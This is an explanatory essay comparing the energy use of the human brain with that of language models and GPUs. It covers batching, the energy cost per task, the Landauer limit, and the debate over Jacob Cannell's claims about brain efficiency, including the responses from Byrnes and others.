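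In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used by Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. In ordinary conversation on a B200, it used 0.15 joules per token. At two tokens per word, that is 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the human figure.

The human figure includes the energy used for seeing, hearing, controlling the body and keeping cells alive. Olin-Ammentorp counts all of it because a person cannot switch these functions off to talk. But a demanding task adds only about one watt to the brain's power use, which at 3.3 words a second is also 0.3 joules per word. The brain therefore appears to use twenty times as much energy per word as Qwen 3 32B, or about the same amount, depending on whether the calculation includes energy the brain would have used anyway.

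The measurement of Qwen 3 32B is also incomplete, because it covers only the GPU. Chung and colleagues note that such chips account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's energy use. Qwen 3 32B is also much smaller than the largest models. For models with more than 200 billion weights, Oviedo and colleagues estimated that a typical answer of about 300 tokens uses 0.31 watt-hours (about 1,100 joules), including the rest of the server and the cooling. That is about 3.7 joules per token, or 5 to 7 joules per word, almost exactly the human figure. The machines' advantage therefore depends on choosing a fairly small model and counting only the GPU's energy.

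Some words also take more thought than others. Chatting takes little preparation, but a doctor may study a scan for ten minutes before writing one sentence about it. The figure of six joules per word leaves out the energy the doctor's brain uses during those ten minutes, and the equivalent figure for a model leaves out the energy used for any reasoning before it answers.

### Why the result depends on batching

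A language model uses little energy per word only when it serves many requests at once, which engineers call batching. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip needs all the weights the model uses. The H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory beside the processor but only about 50 megabytes of faster memory on the processor itself, so it has to move nearly all the weights to the processor for every token. Once a weight arrives, the chip can apply it to one user's text or to a hundred users' texts, so batching spreads the energy used to move it across many requests.

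Suppose that a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. The H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 21 milliseconds. At the chip's full 700 watts, the pass uses about 15 joules. A model serving one person gets a single token for that energy, and a word takes 20 to 30 joules, several times the brain's 6. If the same pass serves 100 people, the shared part falls to 0.15 joules per token. (A chip that is mostly waiting for memory draws less than its full power, so these figures are somewhat high.)

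Olin-Ammentorp describes the relationship with a simple formula. If *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the fixed energy for loading the weights and *m* is the energy that each request adds, then

energy per token ≈ (*mb* + *k*) / *b* = *m* + *k*/*b*.

For a single user, the energy is *m* + *k*. As the batch grows, the second term shrinks and the energy approaches *m*. Once it is close to *m*, a larger batch saves almost no energy and makes each user wait longer for the next token.

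Measurements match the formula. Chung and colleagues tested 46 models and found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Qwen 3 32B used 0.21 joules per token with a batch of 128 conversations and 0.15 with 512. When it reasoned at length, it used 0.31 joules per token, because the chip stores a running record of every conversation and the longer records left room for only 128 conversations. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports 0.34 to 2.4 joules per token for batches of 16 on an H200, a successor to the H100.

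A model running at home for a single user uses more energy per token than one serving many users at once. In tests on consumer hardware, *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports 3,590 joules per prompt for a reasoning model with only 4 billion weights. The model wrote about 1,970 tokens in 29 seconds, or 1.8 joules per token. That is twelve times what Qwen 3 32B used per token with a batch of 512, although Qwen has eight times as many weights. The GPUs were different, so batching explains only part of the gap.

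Ignoring batching has also led people to overstate AI's energy use. Oviedo and colleagues argue that estimates based on unbatched models were 4 to 20 times too high for large commercial services. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, they estimated 0.09 watt-hours per query, compared with about 1 watt-hour in an unbatched test after adjusting for precision.

The brain uses 6 joules per word without batching. It thinks for only one person, and its synapses compute where their strengths are stored, so it has no weights to fetch. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell calculates that an artificial network as large as a brain would use about 3,000 joules on each pass to fetch its weights, moving 10¹⁵ bits across 3 centimetres of a GPU. At 100 passes a second, one artificial mind would need 300 kilowatts. If 1,000 copies of that mind shared each fetch, each copy would need 300 watts, which is why he expects such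 minds to run in large groups.

GPUs are most economical when they run many copies of the same model, each working on something different. No brain works this way, and the arrangement suits a data centre better than a robot that has to react on its own. Hardware that keeps memory and computing in the same place has its clearest advantage when a machine serves a single user.

### Energy per task

Energy per task includes the hidden reasoning that energy per word leaves out. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of AI energy use and adjusts them all to cover the server and cooling, but not idle machines or chip manufacturing. Its central value for a short chat answer is 0.34 watt-hours, and five estimates for widely used services agree to within a factor of 1.8.

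Estimates of AI's energy use depend on which equipment is counted. Google found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 0.10 when it counted only the active chips on well-used machines in its more efficient data centres. Machines kept idle for reliability and busy periods account for about a tenth of the higher figure. When Oviedo and colleagues scaled their own estimates up to a whole service, they added 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking.

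Reasoning takes much more energy, because a model may write thousands of tokens that the user never sees. Chung and colleagues found that models solving problems wrote about ten times as many tokens as models in conversation and used 25 times as much energy per response. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 3.9 watt-hours for a long reasoning query. Bahi's estimate is 4.7 watt-hours, but nine of the ten figures behind it come from one modelling study.

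Agents, which plan and carry out a task over many steps, use even more energy. In eight weeks, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, a programming agent, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model. He estimates that the agent used about 150 watt-hours per prompt and 3 kilowatt-hours on an average day. His brain would use about half a kilowatt-hour a day, or a sixth as much.

That estimate is much less certain than the figures for chat. Hausfather had exact token counts, but the company that runs the model has not published the model's energy use. About 96% of the tokens were earlier material that the model processed again at each step, and he had to guess how much energy this takes. His plausible range is 60 to 290 watt-hours per prompt. Bahi's figure for an agent task is Hausfather's estimate, so it is not independent evidence.

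*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports measurements of the energy AI agents used to work on engineering problems on a local device. Twelve attempts at power-system problems used 42 to 102 watt-hours each. The device drew only 25 to 34 watts on average, hardly more than a brain, but one successful attempt to locate a fault took nearly three hours.

The last column of the table shows how long a 20-watt brain could run on the same energy.

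| Task | Watt-hours | Running time for a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Google's measurement) | 0.24 | 43 seconds |
| Short chat answer (Bahi) | 0.34 (range 0.16 to 0.99) | 1 minute |
| Reasoning answer (Bahi) | 4.7 (range 1.1 to 34) | 14 minutes |
| Local engineering agent, one attempt | 79 (range 42 to 102) | 4 hours |
| Coding agent, one prompt (The Climate Brink) | 150 (range 60 to 290) | 7.5 hours |

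Whether the machine is more efficient depends on how long a person would need for the same result. A chat answer of 250 words would take more than a minute just to say aloud, so a service that uses 0.34 watt-hours to produce it uses about as much energy as a brain would, or less if the person has to look anything up. The coding agent uses less energy than the programmer's brain only on tasks that would take the programmer more than seven and a half hours. If the calculation includes the programmer's whole body, at about 100 watts, the threshold falls to an hour and a half. None of these figures includes the energy used to train the model, or to raise and educate the person.

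These comparisons go out of date quickly. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, while the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles only about every two years. Better hardware can explain only a small part of that fall. Most of it must have come from smaller or better-designed models that need fewer operations per answer, and from software that leaves chips idle less often. Cannell's limits apply to the energy each operation needs and don't set a minimum number of operations for a task.

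## How close is the brain to the physical limits of computation?

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but no minimum for computing in general. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

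The limit follows from counting states. A bit can be 0 or 1 before it is erased but is always 0 afterwards, so erasing it halves the machine's number of possible states. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states of the machine and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must make up for the loss by absorbing heat. Copying a new bit over an old one has the same effect, because the pair goes from four possible combinations (00, 01, 10 or 11) to two (00 or 11).

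This heat is so small that nobody measured it until about 2012. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the experiment, in which physicists used a laser to trap a tiny bead in a pair of energy wells and tracked it as it flipped between them. The formula holds only for a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute pointed out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). A bit that is nearly always 0 contains less information, so erasing it can release less heat.

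At the Landauer limit of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. That is about 70 million bits per synaptic operation if the brain performs 10¹⁴ of them a second, or 7 million if it performs 10¹⁵. Unless a synaptic operation has to erase millions of bits, the brain uses far more energy than the Landauer limit requires.

Yudkowsky estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the physical limit, and attributed this to the thousands of ions that neurons pump across each stretch of membrane after a spike. Cannell estimated that it is within about ten times the limit for a conventional machine of the same size. They agree fairly well about how much energy the brain uses, but disagree about the minimum it should be compared with.

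### Why reliable switching takes more energy

A physical bit needs protection from heat, which can flip it. The bit behaves like a ball in one of two wells separated by an energy barrier *E*. Thermal motion carries the ball over the barrier with a probability of about e^(−*E*/*kT*) at each attempt. Physicists usually give such energies in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing a potential difference of one volt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

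At room temperature the Landauer limit, *kT* ln 2, is about 0.018 eV. An energy barrier of 0.02 eV fails nearly half the time, one of 0.1 eV about once in 50 attempts, and one of 1 eV about once in 10¹⁷. A graphics chip has billions of transistors that switch about a billion times a second, so it needs about 1 eV per bit, roughly 50 times the Landauer limit. Faster erasure also takes more energy, and a machine can approach the limit only by erasing very slowly. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* therefore uses 0.1 eV for an unreliable bit and 1 eV for a reliable one.

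*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, replied that a machine needs a high energy barrier but does not have to lose all of that energy. Ordinary chips turn all of it into heat at every switch. A better machine could recover most of it, and a paper by the computer scientist Michael Frank, which Cannell himself cites, makes this point explicitly.

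DaemonicSigil then used a detailed model in *Time and Energy Costs to Erase a Bit* to conclude that energy on the order of *kT* is enough to erase a bit with high reliability. Cannell objected that the calculation gives an average over many bits, whereas logic circuits have to erase a particular bit at a particular time. Both accept a figure of about 1 eV for present technology. This part of the dispute concerns a factor of 50, which is small compared with Yudkowsky's factor of half a million.

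### Cannell's estimate for wiring

Cannell makes separate estimates for the brain's wiring and its synapses. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of a 1 eV electron. Each tile copies a bit from its neighbour and erases whatever it held before. Sending a reliable bit along any wire takes at least 1 eV, and each half of a wire is itself a wire, so the two halves together need at least 2 eV. Dividing again gives 4 eV, and the division stops only at single tiles, so the minimum is 1 eV per tile.

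The result is 1 eV, or about 10⁻¹⁹ joules after rounding, for each bit and each nanometre. A millimetre contains a million nanometres, so a bit needs about 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre, or 100 femtojoules (fJ, each 10⁻¹⁵ joules). With unreliable bits of 0.1 eV it needs 10 fJ. Cannell then multiplies three numbers:

- energy per bit per nanometre, about 10⁻¹⁹ joules;
- total length of axons and dendrites, about 10¹⁸ nanometres;
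- average traffic, about 10 bits a second.

The product is 10⁻¹⁹ × 10¹⁸ × 10 = 1 watt. He allows that lower reliability or less traffic could reduce it to about 0.1 watts. Estimates of the actual power use of the brain's long-distance signalling range from about 0.25 to 3.5 watts, so by this calculation the wiring uses close to the minimum power.

Cannell's assumed wiring length is reasonable, since Lennie's figure of 100 millimetres of axon for each of 19 billion cortical neurons gives a total of 1.9 × 10⁹ metres, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ nanometres. The assumed traffic looks too high. Cannell elsewhere assumes one event per synapse every two seconds, and at that rate each spike would have to carry 20 bits, whereas spikes at the relay synapse between the eye and the cortex carry about 3.6 bits. At 3.6 bits per spike, the traffic would fall to 1.8 bits a second and the minimum power to about 0.2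 watts. With Lennie's firing rate of 0.16 spikes a second, the minimum would be about 0.06 watts.

### Cannell's estimate for synapses

Cannell treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier whose output is the number of charged particles it lets through. Chance partly determines whether each particle crosses, so this number fluctuates. If about *N* particles carry the signal, the fluctuation is about √*N*, and the receiving cell can distinguish only about √*N* levels.

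An 8-bit number has 256 levels, so 8-bit precision needs about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell rounds this to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication uses 10,000 eV, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The whole brain then needs 0.16 watts for 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 1.6 watts for 10¹⁵, close to his estimate of 0.1 to 1 watt.

Real synapses use numbers of this size. Cannell notes that about 100,000 ions cross the receiving membrane in a typical synaptic event, roughly ten times the number of transmitter molecules. Lennie's energy budget implies about 420,000 sodium ions per successful event. His total energy for the event, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, is ten times Cannell's minimum.

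In the comments on Gietelink Oldenziel's post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Yudkowsky said that this conclusion failed a basic sanity check. A spike at a synapse releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules, thousands of ions flow into the next cell, and the cells later pump all of it back. Each of these steps is irreversible. He could not see why an efficient machine would need so many particles to pass on one signal. Another commenter asked whether Cannell thought the exact amount of transmitter was meaningful.

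In Cannell's view, a synapse reads a stored weight, multiplies, passes the result on and updates the weight, which would take a digital circuit 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. Assuming 1 eV for each transistor and ten times that for the wires between them, the circuit would use at least as much energy as a real synapse. He wrote that a synapse will seem hugely wasteful to anyone who thinks it only passes on a single yes or no, but he considers that view easy to refute.

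The estimate depends on how precise a synapse is. Each bit of precision removed cuts the number of particles needed by a factor of four. Cannell cites measurements that put average precision at around 5 bits, which needs only about 1,000 particles. That lowers the minimum power for 10¹⁴ operations a second from 0.16 watts to less than 2 milliwatts. But he argues that synapses vary in precision, and that the most precise ones account for most of the average energy because energy rises so steeply with precision. He also notes that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn, though fewer to run.

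The second reply is weaker than it looks because Cannell's energy figure is for each use of a weight. A network may have to store a weight to 8 bits so that many small changes can add up, but it doesn't have to use all 8 bits every time a signal passes. Many synapses also release no neurotransmitter for some of the spikes that arrive, and a synapse that fails half the time is not accurate to one part in 256.

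One participant in Gietelink Oldenziel's thread objected that the number of operations needed to simulate a synapse does not measure how much useful work the synapse does. A computer might need 10¹⁵ operations a second to simulate the gas in a container, but nobody would say the gas performs them. Cannell answered that wasted operations are a fault of software, and that engineers rate chips by their operations per second regardless of how well a program uses them.

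Cannell also uses GPUs as an indirect check. A 2021 GPU used about 100 watts to switch its transistors, while single-electron transistors doing the same logic at the same speed would need about 1 watt. Counting the wires between transistors, he estimates that the GPU used about ten times as much power as its practical limit. The brain does a similar number of operations on about a thirtieth of the power, so he infers that the brain must be near the limit as well. This comparison again assumes that a synaptic operation is worth about as much as a GPU operation.

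### Moving a bit and erasing a bit

DaemonicSigil raised a more basic objection to the wiring estimate, that moving a bit does not erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever catches it could in principle recover the energy that set it moving. Thermodynamics therefore sets no minimum energy for communication. DaemonicSigil also rejected the figure of about 6,000 eV that Cannell's method gives for an 8-bit multiplication. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases 16 bits. At 0.02 eV per bit, the minimum is 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times less.

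Cannell does not dispute the physics of the hard drive. He wrote in the original essay that light can carry signals with almost no loss. But its wavelength is about a thousand times that of the electrons in a chip, so optical parts are too bulky for the short connections that make up most of a brain or a processor. He considers superconducting wires, which also avoid the loss, even less practical. DaemonicSigil disagreed about the wires because some materials superconduct at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so a designer could cool the machine.

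A similar objection applies to the 0.32 eV figure. It includes only the energy needed to erase the numbers discarded at the end, whereas an ordinary multiplier loses energy in every transistor and wire during the calculation. To approach 0.32 eV, a machine would have to avoid erasing its intermediate results, which is the aim of reversible computing.

Ordinary logic constantly discards information. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three possible inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. Charles Bennett began studying how to build computations from reversible steps in 1973, according to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*. A reversible computer saves its intermediate results as it works, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to clear everything else without discarding information. This takes extra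 time or extra memory, and Bennett and others spent decades working out how to trade one for the other.

Cannell sets reversible computers aside mainly because of noise. An ordinary chip dissipates energy to restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step. A reversible computer that skips this restoration accumulates errors, and Cannell cites a proof by Siamak Taati that one idealised class of reversible machines rapidly loses all its stored information when exposed to noise. The computer can remove errors only by erasing them, which uses some of the energy it saved. The amount depends on how often errors occur. Cannell wrote in 2023 that engineers had not agreed that reversible computers are viable, and that hardly anyone besides Frank and some graduate students was working on them.

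DaemonicSigil replied that people treat a thermodynamic limit as close to proof because thermodynamics has survived every revolution in physics, whereas Cannell's claim depends on optical parts being bulky and superconductors being awkward, and so is a forecast that nobody will find a way round those difficulties. Cannell accepted that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation", and that he had sometimes left out the qualifier.

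### How wires lose energy

Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that Cannell's tiles are wrong even for ordinary metal wires. To send a signal on a chip, a transistor connects one end of a wire to a high or low voltage, the whole wire takes on that voltage, and a transistor at the other end responds. The wire and the metal around it form an unintended capacitor, a pair of conductors that store charge. Charging or discharging it turns about *CV*² of energy into heat, where *C* is the capacitance and *V* is the voltage.

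Neither *C* nor *V* depends on the wavelength of an electron. Byrnes considers a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal crosses the wire in a small fraction of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Neighbouring stretches never hold different bits, and no stretch has to copy a bit from the next and erase its own.

Chips could save energy by sending signals through their wires at a lower voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 20*kT*/*q*, or 500 millivolts, where *q* is the charge of an electron. At lower voltages, heat pushes too many electrons through a switch that should be off. A wire needs only enough voltage for the signal to stand out from the wire's own electrical noise. For a wire with an impedance *Z* of 100 ohms and signals at a frequency *f* of 3 gigahertz, Byrnes estimates this voltage as 20√(*kTZf*), or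 about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so chips lose (500 ÷ 0.7)², or about 500,000, times more energy in their wires than they would at the lower voltage.

His model also explains why Cannell's figure resembles measurements. A wire's capacitance per metre is about ten times the permittivity of free space (8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre), and each bit differs from the previous one only half the time. At 0.5 volts, the loss is then ½ × 10 × 8.85 × 10⁻¹² × 0.5², or 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per metre. This equals 11 fJ per millimetre, at the bottom of Cannell's range of 10 to 100. Byrnes regards the agreement as a coincidence. It holds only as long as engineers run wires at the voltage that transistors need.

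Another participant traced the tiles to *Science and Engineering Beyond Moore's Law*, a 2012 paper by Ralph Cavin, Victor Zhirnov and a colleague. The paper describes the densest possible processor, in which each switch has to copy its output to about four others a few nanometres away. The energy is used for the copying, and the paper spreads it over the short wires involved as a convenience. For long wires, the paper uses the same capacitance formula as Byrnes.

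Participants also gave examples of wires that would use less energy than Cannell's minimum. In Gietelink Oldenziel's thread, Byrnes described a wire one nanometre thick inside a grounded tube ten times as wide. Carrying signals of 10 millivolts, it would lose 0.0012 fJ per bit per millimetre. The pseudonymous spxtr, a physicist who works on nanoelectronics, chose a commercially available rigid coaxial cable. When a signal of 1 watt at 5 gigahertz enters 100 metres of this cable, about 0.9 watts turns into heat. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives a capacity of about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the heat by the capacity and the length gives about 0.05 fJ per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than the lower end of Cannell's range.

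Cannell answered that real cable links use 1 to 5 fJ. spxtr pointed out that those figures include the powered electronics at each end. But the calculation assumes perfect coding, which no device achieves, and Cannell had asked for a measured example. A coaxial cable is also far too thick to wire a brain or a chip. Byrnes's nanometre wire is thin enough, but its 10 millivolts are far below the roughly 500 that an ordinary transistor needs to switch reliably.

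Byrnes knows of several devices that might make such weak signals usable, including tiny voltage converters, mechanical switches and transistors that rely on quantum tunnelling. He thinks at least some are physically sound, but he is "not particularly holding [his] breath" for them to reach commercial chips. He and Cannell therefore have similar expectations for hardware in the near future, but they disagree about whether a law of nature is the reason.

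Byrnes allows that each message may need up to about 20*kT*, regardless of the wire's length. If delivering a spike to a synapse took that much energy, 10¹⁴ deliveries a second would need about 9 microwatts. Cannell's figure for the brain's wiring is 1 watt, about a hundred thousand times more.

### Cannell's reply and the prize contest

In the comments under Byrnes's post, Cannell called his use of the word "fundamental" regrettable. He had meant that a designer faces a trade-off between energy and size. Thick wires and light waves use less energy per bit but take up more room, while nanometre-scale wires that lose their signal energy use around 1 eV per bit per nanometre. He thought carbon nanotubes might reduce this energy a thousandfold, because electrons travel much further between collisions in them than in copper, but signals would be slower.

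He still saw evidence for a real barrier, because evolution and engineering used very different materials but needed similar amounts of energy to send a bit over a given distance. By his figures, the thinnest axons use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, similar to copper wires on chips, and sheathed axons use about 5 × 10⁻²¹, similar to coaxial cables.

The similarity for thin axons holds up when checked against Lennie's figures for cortical axons, which give 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre for each spike, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ per bit at 3.6 bits a spike. But Merkle calculated the figure for sheathed axons from the membrane's voltage and capacitance, and Byrnes uses the same two quantities for metal wires. Axons and wires both lose energy by charging a capacitor, at voltages within a factor of ten of each other, which would make their losses similar even if neither were near a physical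 limit.

The contest ended in July 2023, after more than a hundred comments. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil won $150 each, and Cannell put up part of the money. Erdil had pressed both sides to state exactly where they disagreed and had first suggested the cable example. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he judged entries as a layman, on whether they brought new and substantial technical arguments, so the prizes were not a ruling on who was right. He had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view but had become "much more skeptical", and he thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in brain and computer design sensible.

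### Size and cooling

Cannell's claim that the brain is near the limit "given its size" depends partly on heat. A smaller brain would have shorter wires and use less energy in them, so he has to explain why nobody should simply build one. He answers that shrinking a brain leaves the energy used by its synapses unchanged, so the resulting heat has to escape through a smaller surface. He calculates that if a brain could lose heat only by radiation, one of normal size would reach a temperature near the boiling point of water, and one with a tenth of the radius would reach about 1,180 kelvins.

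The illustration uses a surface of 0.01 square metres, but a sphere with the brain's volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres has nearly five times that area. With the larger surface, 10 watts would give about 246 kelvins, well below freezing. A more important problem, raised by a critic in Gietelink Oldenziel's thread, is that brains and chips lose heat mainly through contact with something cooler, such as blood or a metal heat sink, so the radiation formula has little bearing on either. Cannell replied that he had used the formula only to show the need for cooling, and that this part of the essay was not among its core claims.

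The trade-off is real, since a machine with a tenth of the brain's radius has a hundredth of the surface through which to lose heat. How much it matters depends on the cooling. A brain has to use blood at body temperature and has little energy to spare for pumping it, whereas a data centre can use cold liquid and powerful pumps. Extreme cooling does not help much near the Landauer limit. At a tenth of the absolute temperature, each erasure needs a tenth of the energy, but moving that heat back up to room temperature takes at least nine times that energy, so the total is no lower.

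### How assumptions decide the answer

The next table compares the brain's energy use with several possible minimums, assuming that the brain uses 20 watts and performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. Each operation then uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

| Minimum for one synaptic operation | Joules | How far the brain is above it |
|---|---|---|
| One bit erased | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 70 million times |
| 16 bits erased (DaemonicSigil's 8-bit multiplication) | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4 million times |
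| 128 bits erased | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 500,000 times |
| 5-bit analogue multiplication, 1,000 particles at 0.1 eV | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 12,000 times |
| 8-bit analogue multiplication, 100,000 particles at 0.1 eV | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 125 times |
| The same, with Cannell's 1 watt for wiring | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 17 times |

With 10¹⁵ operations a second, the last figure falls to about 8, which is Cannell's "within an order of magnitude". His result depends on the higher count, 8-bit precision and the tile model of wires. Yudkowsky's factor of half a million happens to match the result for 128 erasures per operation at the lower count. With 128 erasures per operation, the brain would have to perform 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, half a million times Cannell's lower count, to be almost exactly at the Landauer limit. An estimate of the brain's distance from the limit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the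 number of operations and the minimum energy assumed for each.

### Near the limit for which machine?

The brain is probably nowhere near the physical limits of computation. The physicist Jess Riedel gave a general reason in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). People can build special devices that come close to Landauer's minimum, and power stations come close to the thermodynamic limits on engines, but useful, scalable computers are "not remotely close". Riedel called getting close an extraordinarily hard engineering problem, and said it is reasonable to guess that brains have not solved it either, even if they are very efficient in other ways.

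Cannell's claim is much stronger for machines made from conventional parts. At Byrnes's figure of 11 fJ per bit per millimetre, the metal wires in today's chips would carry the brain's traffic over the same total length on about 0.1 watts, even at Cannell's generous 10 bits a second. The brain's long-distance signalling uses a few times to a few tens of times more. But engineers cannot yet pack a million kilometres of wire into a litre with a processor at every junction, so the signals would have to travel further. The brain's wiring is good by this standard, though conventional wires may improve on it by one or two orders of magnitude.

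We can't judge the efficiency of synapses from physics alone, because it depends on how much precision thinking needs. If each synapse has to deliver an 8-bit result every time it is active, synapses too are within about a factor of ten of what analogue parts can do. If 4 or 5 bits are enough, the same kind of part could work with a hundredth of the charge or less, and the brain would be wasteful even by conventional standards.

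## Is the brain also near-optimal in speed, memory and learning?

A machine could use as much energy as the brain and still think better if it worked faster, stored more or learned from less experience. Cannell therefore argues that the brain also does about as well on these measures as its power supply allows.

### Speed

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest axons carry spikes at about 100 metres a second. A computer chip runs about a billion cycles a second, and its signals travel at roughly half the speed of light, so it is about a million times faster in both respects. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell calculates that transistors at the brain's low voltage could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons, so he thinks the difference comes from power rather than voltage.

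If every operation uses the same energy, power rises in proportion to speed. A machine with as many synapses as the brain and the same energy efficiency would draw 10 watts at 1 kilohertz (a thousand cycles a second), about 10 kilowatts at 1 megahertz and about 10 megawatts at 1 gigahertz. No animal the size of a person could eat enough to supply 10 kilowatts, and Cannell estimates that a brain-sized object drawing 10 megawatts would be far hotter than the surface of the sun.

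An AI company could easily supply ten kilowatts, which is about what a single server with eight H100s draws. On Cannell's assumptions, running slowly reduces power but saves no energy per thought, because the faster machine would finish each one in a thousandth of the time.

Clock speed is a poor measure of how fast a language model thinks. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* examines Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100. The A100's clock runs at 1.41 gigahertz, a million times faster than a neuron. Multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) takes the chip at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds if the job is large enough to keep it busy. A typical model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications in sequence in each, so one pass takes at least 20 milliseconds. At two passes per word, the model writes a word in 40 milliseconds, about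 seven times faster than a person, who takes 300 milliseconds to speak one.

### Memory

GPUs lose much of their speed because they process a large network piece by piece. Cannell argues that the brain avoids this by trading speed for memory. A machine with a fixed power supply can read only a limited amount of memory per second, so the larger its memory, the less often it can read all of it.

He prefers the vast one because a learner needs room to store its experience. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime, from 10 billion glimpses of about 100,000 bits each after compression. The brain's synapses also hold about 10¹⁵ bits, at 5 bits each, and he thinks the match is probably not a coincidence. But a learner doesn't have to keep everything it sees, and people forget most of it, so the match is weak evidence that a mind needs this much storage.

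The brain's storage is large by the standards of chips. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 4.7 bits each and gets 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest of the 170 accelerators in his survey holds 288 gigabytes, which is 200 to 2,000 times less. Linked together, about 740 H100s could hold 59 terabytes and read all of it 40 times a second, but with their servers they would draw nearly a megawatt, and such a machine is economical only if it processes many inputs at once (batching).

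Keeping memory separate from the processor takes extra time and energy, partly because of geometry. The capacity of a flat memory grows with its area, but the wires that connect it to a processor have to cross its edge. If engineers double its length and width, it holds four times as many bits but has room for only twice as many wires, so reading everything takes twice as long. The average bit also travels twice as far and uses twice the energy. A synapse computes where it stores its strength, so a brain with four times as many synapses can still use all of them at once.

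The brain uses only a small part of its memory at any moment. At Olin-Ammentorp's average of 0.7 spikes a second, it uses about 41 to 410 terabytes of stored synaptic strengths each second. Between 12 and 125 H100s could read that much in the same time, but they would have difficulty reading only the strengths needed, because GPUs read memory efficiently in long runs. The brain's advantage is therefore larger in memory capacity than in the rate at which memory is read.

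### Circuit depth

Because people recognise pictures quickly, Cannell infers that the brain uses few processing steps. Each step takes about 10 milliseconds to gather a few spikes and pass on a result, so even a full second allows only about 100 steps. He extends this inference from vision to the rest of the cortex, because cortical tissue is similar everywhere and can learn to handle sound instead of sight if its inputs change. He concludes that the fastest possible minds will be brain-like, since brains already think in close to the fewest possible steps.

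A commenter on the essay objected that neurons are too slow for evolution to have used algorithms with many sequential steps. Suppose an algorithm could recognise a picture with far fewer operations in total, but needed 1,000 steps in sequence. At 10 milliseconds a step, an animal would take ten seconds to recognise a predator. That would be too slow however little energy the algorithm needed, so the brain's algorithms may be optimal only among those with few sequential steps.

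The commenter gave the example of a programmer who has to calculate the sine of an angle. With only 2 clock cycles, the program has to look up the answer in a huge stored table. With 10, it can first reduce the angle to a standard range and use a much smaller table, and with 200 it can calculate the answer from a formula and store almost nothing. Part of the brain's memory may similarly hold answers that a faster machine could work out as needed. In that case, the brain would have a large memory partly because it is slow, whereas Cannell treats slowness as something the brain accepts in exchange for a large memory.

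Cannell replied that counting steps leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from a distance, and that parallel methods with memory nearby usually need less energy overall. He also pointed out that serial speed is hard to increase. A conventional processor with tens of billions of transistors has a few dozen cores and a clock not much faster than a GPU's, while a GPU with as many transistors has tens of thousands of arithmetic units. The commenter accepted that parallel hardware matters but suggested that an AGI could combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one, which Cannell's point about energy doesn't rule out.

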